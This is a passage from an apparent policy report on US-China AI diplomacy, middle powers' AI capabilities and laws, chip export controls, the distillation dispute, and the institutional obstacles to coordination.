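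These advisers want different things from cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as exchanges on testing methods and joint exercises. She worries in particular that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would share incident reports and test methods only on equal terms, and says that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. She also insists that developing countries be included. In an essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead. It also warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

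### Is the concern sincere?

Sceptics argue that China's safety language serves other purposes. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's political goals constrain scientists and companies, whatever they personally believe. Chatham House interprets "human control" in Xi's speech to mean control by party bodies in practice. Basu thinks Beijing wants to spread its state-centred approach to AI through international institutions. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, writes approvingly that countries that adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the standards that come with them.

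Past talks have also left some Americans doubtful. A critic named Hart tells Axios in *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that China used earlier meetings mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong safety commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

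Diplomacy explains only part of what Chinese officials have done. Xi raised loss of control over AI with the Politburo six months before he raised it in front of foreign guests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) had already noted more attention to AI safety in national security planning, where the audience is mainly domestic. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards and did not count politically sensitive answers as a danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that China cares about the same risks as Americans do. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that party definitions of safety still have a large role in the regulator's tests. Both observations are accurate, because the laboratory and the regulator have different jobs.

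The Chinese Communist Party's desire for political control can also be a reason to fear powerful AI, since a party that tolerates no rival source of power has little cause to welcome a machine that nobody can control. As Webster notes, Xi's idea of control may be broader than that of safety researchers, but it would surely include preventing the disasters they worry about. Sceptics therefore have better reason to doubt that China will make sacrifices to prevent such disasters than to doubt that its leaders want to avoid them.

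New rules could help show whether China's safety language is mainly about domestic control or reflects fear of catastrophe. If it is mainly about control, regulators will keep adding tests for political content. If they fear catastrophe, they should eventually require tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, give evaluators access to unreleased models, and block the release of models that fail. Hart suggests watching whether technical experts join the Chinese delegation at future talks. If China published a serious failure in one of its own models, that would be even stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe, since it would damage the country's image as a responsible developer.

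If Beijing restricted open weights, export controls alone would not be enough to establish its motive. If it kept a model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it freely, the aim would probably be to protect technology. Limits that also applied at home would suggest that officials considered the model itself dangerous.

China's lack of burdensome AI restrictions so far is only weak evidence that its officials' stated concern about AI risk is insincere. They may be concerned but believe they can wait until a danger appears in American models. That would change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead, because new dangers would then appear first in Chinese models.

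## What do India, the Gulf states, Brazil and others bring, and what do they want?

Apart from China, the emerging powers have no frontier training to restrain, but they have customers, engineers, electricity and sites for data centres. Many see AI mainly as something they lack. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai write that developing countries tend to care most about uses such as warnings for farmers, public health and digital identity, and less about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

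These countries spend far less on AI than the leaders do. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. India's national AI programme has about $1.25 billion for five years, less than the five American companies are expected to invest in a day.

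The table uses figures that Cai and Guan collected. The first column gives each country's rank among about 190 governments by their readiness to use AI.

| Country | Readiness rank | Data centres | People online | Main public effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | No figure | Over 95% | HUMAIN, a state-backed AI company |
| UAE | 19 | 57 | Nearly 100% | National AI Strategy 2031 |
| Brazil | 22 | 200 | 84% | AI plan of about 23 billion reais for 2024–2028 |
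| India | 27 | 296 | 65% | IndiaAI Mission, about $1.25 billion over five years |
| Indonesia | 46 | 198 | 73% | National AI Strategy 2020–2045 |
| South Africa | 65 | 64 | 78% | None in force |

The data-centre column shows the number of buildings, not their computing power. The UAE has far fewer data centres than Indonesia, but one of its sites may soon be among the largest in the world.

### India

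Cai and Guan consider India's capabilities the most comprehensive in the Global South. The country has a large software industry, national systems for digital identity and payments, and more than 900 million people online. Its researchers produce about 7.6% of the world's AI publications, and AI hiring grew faster there in 2024 than in any other country. It still relies on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and the best AI models.

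The IndiaAI Mission has deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI. That is about 0.2% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, but it would still matter under the strictest treaty proposals. If all 38,000 were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and worked as one cluster, they could exceed the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. India's chips vary in type and are spread across several places, so this is not a near-term prospect, but inspectors would still have to count them.

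India's government presents AI as a way to deliver public services, with slogans such as "Making AI Work for India". An outsider would deal first with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which runs the IndiaAI Mission. In 2025 the ministry set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and research bodies that can study models and advise but cannot order a company to change one. The software association NASSCOM speaks for much of the industry, and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, collects reports of cyberattacks.

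India calls its foreign policy "strategic autonomy", which means working with rival powers without binding itself to any of them. It belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia, and to Pax Silica, an American-led group that wants to make the AI supply chain less dependent on China. Prokerala's *India takes leadership role in US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026) reports that the group has grown from seven members in December 2025 to 26, and that India joined in February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi. The United States has also gathered signatures, including India's, for related texts. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) describes a broader effort in June, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) covers a November declaration with only ten signatories.

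In December 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, announced that India and other members would chair five working groups on AI, critical minerals, semiconductor investment, private capital and protecting sensitive technology from cyberattack. Pax Silica has a $250 million fund, but Helberg ruled out joint retaliation if a country such as China put economic pressure on a member. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in a 2025 review, so India has good reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

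Pax Silica gives India a say in who supplies whom. It is much less suited to controlling frontier AI, because China would have little reason to trust inspections by a group that exists to reduce dependence on China.

### Saudi Arabia and the UAE

The Gulf states have capital, energy and governments that can act quickly. The UAE appointed the world's first minister of state for AI in 2017, and its concentration of AI talent grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025, faster than any other country's. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI and other American partners. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, on a campus that may eventually reach five gigawatts. One gigawatt could power about a million H100s, which at full use would pass the draft treaty's training limit in under 20 minutes, so any serious agreement on training would have to cover the site.

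Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services, models and applications. Press reports have mentioned an AI infrastructure project worth up to $100 billion. Cai and Guan list the country's weaknesses as limited domestic talent, a young research system and limited transparency.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American permission to buy the best AI chips, and the terms keep changing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including both of them, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. That November, the US Commerce Department let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The US eased its licensing for the UAE further in 2026, but a later administration could tighten it again.

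Both sides can bargain over these licences. Without negotiating a treaty, Washington can attach conditions on security and on who uses the chips, and could in principle demand access for inspectors. The Gulf states can offer investment and electricity in return. They also have a reason to keep some Chinese suppliers, in case they lose the American ones.

In the UAE, an outsider would deal with the minister's office, G42, the state investor Mubadala and the Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the Falcon models. In Saudi Arabia, the main bodies are HUMAIN and the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority. Since a small circle makes the important decisions, an understanding with them could take effect quickly, but there are few independent critics to notice if it is broken.

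### Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa

Brazil has a big market, an active regulator and diplomats who are used to writing compromise texts. It used its G20 presidency in 2024 to link AI to development. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 that would impose binding duties on developers, but the lower house had not approved it by the end of July 2026. Congress and the science ministry therefore matter most for influencing the rules. The foreign ministry matters most for gaining Brazil's support abroad.

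Brazil could also lose from the boom in data centres. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that Latin American and other middle-income states may supply sites and low-paid data work without gaining influence over the technology.

Indonesia is the most populous country in Southeast Asia, and about 80% of its public views AI positively. Its infrastructure is uneven across thousands of islands, and its regulators cannot always enforce the commitments in its strategies. Much of its influence comes through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has a voluntary AI guide. Because the guide is voluntary, governments with very different abilities can all sign it, and they don't have to choose between American, European and Chinese rules. Outsiders would deal with Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs as well as with ASEAN.

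South Africa has about a quarter of the continent's data centres and speaks for African interests in the G20 and BRICS. It withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found AI-fabricated citations in it. The draft had proposed bodies including a regulator, an ombudsman and a safety research institute, but the country lacks the money and staff for most of them. For now, the natural contacts are the communications department and the Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa, founded in 2022. South Africa is also the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, so its diplomats can discuss inspections with some authority.

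### Russia

Russia matters to AI agreements mainly because of its nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which lets it veto any resolution to enforce limits on AI. Its main AI developers, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, are well behind the frontier, and Western export controls make advanced chips hard to obtain.

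If the United States and China agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, they would reduce the risk from their own weapons but not the risk of a Russian system misreading a signal. Contact with Russia is difficult because the United States has sanctioned Sberbank and much of Russia's technology industry. The official route is through Russia's foreign ministry, and an unofficial one is through the Russian Academy of Sciences, whose members have discussed arms control with American scientists for decades.

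### What they share and where they part

Access to models became a more pressing concern in 2026. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes how Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in April, at first only to organisations in the United States. When the company wanted to give others access, the American government objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Washington later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, temporarily cutting off the world's access to another leading model, Claude Fable 5. A country whose hospitals or banks rely on such a model has to consider the risk of losing access overnight.

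Downloadable Chinese models are one form of insurance, but Cai and Guan point out that running and adapting them takes chips and skilled staff. They add that most come without their training data, so a government cannot fully audit them.

Skills are another common concern. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, mostly to the richest technology centres. The UAE gains from this movement, while India has long lost people to it but is starting to attract more than it loses.

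These governments all talk about sovereignty but mean different things by it. India and Brazil mostly mean making their own rules and providing public services, while the Gulf states put more weight on owning infrastructure. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson et al., 2026) sets out four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with others, or hedge by using technology from several countries. India hedges more than it aligns. The UAE has moved closer to Washington but would like to keep its options open.

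They also want a vote on international AI rules. They have the most influence in forums whose decisions are least binding, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least in the technical bodies and export-control arrangements that decide what companies can do. The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

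Shared complaints do not make a bloc. Cai and Guan studied about 22 countries and several regional organisations, and asked what each could do and what it wanted. To judge capability they looked at infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, and placed each country in a low, medium or medium-high tier. They left out a "high" tier because virtually no country in the Global South comes near the United States or China in every area. To judge aims they read strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships. They arrived at four types:

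| Type | Examples | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya and most of the African Union | Use AI for farming, health and education |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Prefer flexible regional guidance to binding law |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, UAE; South Africa on some issues | Build national capacity and promote their own rules |
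| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

The sovereignty-shaping states have the most influence, but Cai and Guan warn that they are "not necessarily faithful agents of the South's collective interests". India, for example, can call for fair access to chips on behalf of poorer countries and then compete with them for the same chips. Cai and Guan therefore expect loose cooperation on particular problems, such as local-language data or the price of computing power, rather than a third pole beside Washington and Beijing. Recent deals fit this pattern. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) notes that Canada's new AI strategy names India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as partners, and attributes such partnerships mostly to economic incentives.

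The capability tiers in Cai and Guan's typology rest partly on estimates, some of the data are from different years, and a country could change type within two or three years. Cai and Guan also did not measure how seriously governments take loss of control or engineered pandemics, so the typology helps predict which countries will ask for cheap computing power but not which would accept a limit on training.

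### What their laws cover

Schwab and colleagues address that question more directly. In June and July 2026 they searched the legislation, guidance and strategies of their twenty jurisdictions, which do not include Saudi Arabia, Indonesia or Russia. They split 101 documents into provisions and sorted them into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous conduct, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

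Eleven of the twenty have something in all four areas, but ten have no binding provision at all. The four emerging powers in the sample have little in common:

- India has twenty provisions in nine documents, only one of which is binding. Five of the twenty concern incident reporting, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU. CERT-In's guidelines set a six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents, and India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that trigger it.
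- Brazil has 18 binding provisions, second only to the EU. They include rules for the courts' own use of AI and for synthetic material in election campaigns. None requires a model's developer to assess its risks.
- The UAE has 32 provisions, mostly on evaluation and prohibitions, and none on incident reporting. Nearly three-quarters of the sample's prohibitions related to loss of control are in Emirati documents.
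- South Africa has nothing that qualifies, because it withdrew its only candidate.

The Emirati result is surprising because the UAE is better known for building data centres than for restraining AI. It is less impressive in practice, because only about a fifth of the prohibitions on what AI systems can do are legally binding across the whole sample. But rules can have force without being legally binding. Banks treat guidance from the UAE's central bank as law, for example, because they could lose their licences for ignoring it.

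Across all twenty jurisdictions, 90 of the 127 prohibitions concern how someone uses AI, and only 24 concern what a system can do. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive hacking. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security law, which may contain more such prohibitions. Even so, negotiators who wanted to base a treaty on existing national rules would find very little to build on in the areas where the potential harm is greatest.

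### Do Washington and Beijing need anyone else?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that AI safety advocates look to middle powers to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, but that these countries no longer have that influence. His main example is the EU's AI Act. European governments have delayed it several times, and any developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask Washington to put pressure on Brussels. The UN cannot force a great power to cooperate. Foreign rules worked best when officials could settle them quietly, and AI is now too prominent for that.

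Leicht adds that trying to constrain American companies from abroad can do harm. Open campaigns allow their opponents in Washington to dismiss safety as foreign interference. They also damage the standing of safety advocates at home, because they ask a government to spend its limited influence on a global cause. He discusses a paper from Conjecture and ControlAI in which middle powers threaten to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure unless it changes course. He praises its frank account of what coercion would take, but points out that each participant would do better by abandoning the joint threat.

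Leicht would rather see these countries prepare for AI that others build. They could strengthen their defences against AI-enabled crime, which may hit them early, and plan for job losses that they cannot offset by taxing an American developer. In *The Race Worth Winning*, he and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete in putting AI to use. Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that a country should ask what will remain scarce once intelligence is abundant. For Brazil or Saudi Arabia, that might be minerals or energy.

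Schwab and colleagues agree that these states cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories. However, most of the rules in their sample already concern how people buy and use AI, so the countries have largely made the change that Leicht recommends. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A government could link testing to enforcement without waiting for an international agreement.

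Markets might also provide some leverage. If India, Brazil and several other large economies demanded the same evidence of safety before their ministries bought a model, developers would have a reason to produce it. How much effect this would have depends on a disagreement that Schwab and colleagues describe. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork where the law asks for it. The other is that serious safety measures change the model itself, and because separate versions would be expensive, the strictest large market sets the standard for all. The first view seems right for disclosure rules. The second would apply if buyers insisted on safeguards inside the model, but no emerging power has tried this on its own, and Washington might retaliate.

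Leicht's argument is strongest against the idea that middle powers could force the United States into an agreement. It bears much less on whether an agreement between the two leading powers would work without middle powers. Most of his examples are European, whereas the UAE has plentiful electricity for new data centres, which American companies want and Europe mostly lacks. But its dependence on American chips limits how hard it can bargain.

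There are several arguments for including these states, and each applies to different countries. One is that some states host AI data centres, which applies to the Gulf, where governments would have to admit inspectors. For now, Washington could make inspectors' access a condition of its chip licences, so it may not have to offer much more to win Gulf consent. It would have to offer more if Chinese suppliers could meet Gulf demand. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht expects China to offer complete AI infrastructure to countries that have failed to secure their own, in exchange for long-term dependence.

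A developer that wants to escape an agreement needs chips, electricity and skilled staff as well as a friendly government. The UAE has the electricity and is attracting the staff, and India has the engineers. South Africa and Indonesia are less likely refuges for now. The spread of open-weight models poses a separate risk, because an attack could start in or target any of these countries, even one without a large data centre.

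Some of these countries might also mediate between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes that "technological swing states" can gain influence because AI systems are so opaque. Neither superpower can easily verify the other's claims, so both may value a third party that deals with each of them. Saudi Arabia hosted American and Russian negotiators in 2025, and the UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. But staying non-aligned is getting harder, as the paper acknowledges. Every chip licence and supply-chain pact that ties the UAE or India to Washington makes that country look less neutral to China.

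Legitimacy is harder to weigh. Governments are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write, but negotiations with more participants are slower. *Middle powers in AI governance* warns that broad participation could produce proposals too ambitious for the superpowers to accept. Judging by the priorities that Cai and Guan describe, the proposals seem at least as likely to be not ambitious enough, because a hundred governments might turn a negotiation about dangerous models into one about development funding.

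### Which agreements need which countries

Leicht's scepticism best fits agreements that restrain only what two governments do themselves. If the United States and China renounced AI-driven attacks on each other's hospitals, Brazil's signature would add nothing. They could also start a short pause in frontier training with little outside help, except from the countries that host their companies' data centres. But rules on nuclear command would need to include Russia, and eventually the other nuclear powers, including India.

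Incident alerts and shared tests can begin with two countries and improve as others join. India already has a reporting system with a deadline, and a report of a failure that first appears in Mumbai or São Paulo could warn everyone else. Joining requires little of these governments, and they would not have to force anything on Washington. Defences against misuse depend even less on the superpowers. India or Indonesia can screen orders for synthetic DNA or protect its power grid whatever the superpowers decide, which is also the kind of work Leicht favours.

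Advocates of inclusion are right that any system that counts chips or limits training for years would need these countries. It would need the Gulf states immediately, because of the chips they host, and India soon afterwards. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would become essential as the computation needed to train a dangerous model fell and suitable hardware spread. In return, all of them could reasonably ask for a say in when the limits end.

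## What stands in the way of coordination?

Rivalry between the United States and China is the most visible obstacle to coordination, and it now affects countries that are not competing for the lead. In November 2026, the United States put Brazil and Indonesia on a list of countries from which its chips might be diverted to China, although both countries would eventually have to help enforce any lasting limit on AI training. Other obstacles would remain even if the United States and China trusted each other.

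### American chip controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent such chips abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a Singapore-based supplier, Megaspeed, that served these companies from data centres in Southeast Asia.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies based in China or other countries on an American restricted list, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule applies above 12 million units of computing power on the official scale, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. A cluster that size could pass the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations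 in about 15 days.

Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, so a Brazilian cloud company may need permission that an American competitor in São Paulo does not.

According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the purpose of the US rule on chip exports is to hinder Chinese companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to suspect that any proposal to count or inspect chips is another way to hold their country back, even though a treaty that limited Chinese training would limit American training too. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused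 Washington of interfering in scientific cooperation between China and other countries.

### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

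China would ban some technology exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, the core technology of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information infrastructure, and the design of some advanced AI chips.

If China adopts the draft, foreign testers could still query a Chinese model over the internet, but they might need a licence to receive a copy of it. They could not get a licence for the most sensitive systems. An agreement that relied on inspecting model weights would need an exemption.

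The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malware on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. The timing also makes retaliation a plausible motive, but the controls exempt most of China's AI exports.

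### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but says these companies evaded regional blocks and broke the terms of use, often through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies also say that the companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5.

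The agencies' accusation against DeepSeek is detailed, but some of its dates cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. Later updates to V3 might explain some of the confusion. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it gives Beijing an easy reason to question the rest of the accusation.

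China entirely rejected the US claims about AI distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry responded more mildly and called for closer cooperation, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026).

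The dispute makes joint testing harder because a safety test can look much like distillation. Both involve sending a model thousands of automated questions and recording the answers. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a company did this to a Chinese laboratory testing the company's model for dangerous abilities, the laboratory would get false results without knowing it. Registered accounts for approved testers would solve that problem if both governments could agree on who qualified.

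The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the American argument against a pause. The agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese AI development, and Bessent said that companies that copy American models "can never get ahead of us". If Chinese companies depend on distillation to that extent, they would have little left to copy once they caught up with American companies that had paused. If they could advance further without American models, distillation is less central than the agencies claim.

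### Do controls prevent cooperation or pay for it?

Export controls on chips could give the United States something to trade for Chinese restraint. This would work only if China wants the chips, the United States is willing to make that trade, and China believes the sales would continue.

Chinese demand for American chips is hard to judge. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. Yet Chinese companies rented American chips abroad, so many of these companies evidently want the most powerful chips.

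American willingness to sell is more doubtful. Officials say the controls protect the American lead, and selling better chips would weaken that lead. Tang reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, which would make it harder for a president to promise sales. China also has reason to doubt such a promise. Its commerce ministry said the November rule departed from an understanding between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

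The two governments have made modest agreements despite the controls. They agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in the same month as the distillation advisory, and on human involvement in military decisions three days after the November chip rule. In October the United States told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the order and, in the same statement, asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue.

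These events show that controls and talks can coexist when the talks require little of either side. They do not show that the controls produced the agreements, because China made no visible concession in return for chips. They also do not show what the two governments might have agreed to without the controls. A limit on training would be a better test because it would restrict what the controls are meant to deny China.

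Controls also affect whether a later agreement could work. The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Inspectors would need the same information, which for now only Washington receives. In the longer run, the controls push China to make its own advanced chips, which would be much harder for outsiders to track than chips from the few factories that supply the world today.

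The United States could make its chip export controls less of an obstacle by stating what would lead it to relax them. It might, for example, license chips for a data centre that admitted inspectors from both countries. China could then gain access to chips by agreeing to inspections, but American officials would have to accept Chinese developers training some AI models on American chips.

### Opposition to global governance

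The Trump administration also objects to global governance of AI in principle. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

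Earlier that month, the United States hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the United States pressed them to avoid new rules for AI, and *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) adds that it also pressed them to avoid new oversight bodies. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block a new oversight body on its own.

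The Americans' main economic argument was that an "FDA for AI", a system of approval before release named after the US agency that approves medicines, would delay products and undermine innovation, as IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) puts it. Delay is a real drawback, and the administration applies the same reasoning at home. Its June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A Reuters report carried in TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範* notes that the American position also broadly matches the wishes of the largest AI companies, nearly all of them American.

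Delay is an argument against licensing, but not against incident alerts or shared tests. Kratsios's objection to a global scheme of control is about who decides, so it would apply even to a body that worked quickly. The administration is willing to control AI abroad, but does not want to share that power with an international body. The November chip rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and Commerce threatened penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

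Agreements that create no authority above the two governments would therefore have a better chance. The United States and China could inspect each other's sites directly, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. The administration might also change its position, since its officials do not all agree. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes divisions over AI strategy, and Bessent has played down his differences with the commerce secretary over chips. A serious accident or a new president could also change the US position, though not necessarily in favour of an international body.

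### Different meanings of safety

Governments that all say they want safe AI may have different problems in mind. One may fear a catastrophe, another an attack by a foreign state, and a third being left without the technology.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how far these views can diverge. Asia Society recounts that the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model because adversaries might get around its safeguards. Washington saw the ban as a security measure, but other countries worried about being cut off. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, afterwards sought reassurance about access to American models.

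The same divide appeared in consultations for the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance, held in July 2026. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The result counts governments' submissions roughly equally, regardless of their power, so it is weak evidence of American or Chinese priorities. It does suggest that a conference of all states would not start with loss of control over AI.

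The difficulty between the two leading powers is access to models. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without examining it. In Washington, that can sound like a request for American technology. American laboratories also work closely with security agencies, which makes Beijing suspect that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state.

Such differences block agreement because each side's first request looks to the other like an attempt to change the subject. They can also make a bargain possible, because governments that want different things can trade. Brazil might report AI incidents in return for reliable access to models, without either side having to share the other's main fear. Asia Society suggests that the United States and China start with nuclear and biological misuse, since neither wants other parties to gain those abilities.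 Cyberattacks are harder to start with because each government suspects the other of carrying them out.

Precise definitions would also help. The White House announcement of the incident channel does not define "incident". A list of events, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory or disabling a power grid, would be easier to apply than the word "safety".

### No single office to call

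Even if two leaders wanted the same agreement, their governments might struggle to carry it out. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical testing, security authority, knowledge of industry, diplomacy and access to the top leadership. The table shows where it says each can be found.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
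| Security authority | National Security Agency and cyber agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning and industry ministries |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads these talks, and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Access to the leader | Treasury secretary | Senior party officials such as Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

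On the American side, the center has the most experience testing frontier models, but developers work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure, so a Chinese counterpart could not be sure that a promise from the center would last. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because of his past work at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

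China's foreign ministry can negotiate but lacks the rank to direct the security services or economic ministries. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which looks like a natural partner for the American center, does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

Asia Society's main evidence is the first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the American side, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the dialogue did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of institutions with technical ability and authority. That may be part of the reason, but the new administration also abandoned much of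 its predecessor's AI policy, so a better-staffed dialogue might have ended too.

The November chip rule is some evidence that a determined White House can act despite its divided bureaucracy. The Commerce bureau that issued the rule said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. This approach produced a rule quickly, but it is a poor model for cooperation that must last for years, because it depends on a few people keeping the president's attention.

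Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one or two years. It recommends regular contact between technical bodies, oversight by senior political and security officials, and narrow agreements at first. Each government could also name one office that receives warnings at any hour and knows whom to alert. This incident channel could work without settling who controls frontier AI.

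### Laws, visas and sanctions

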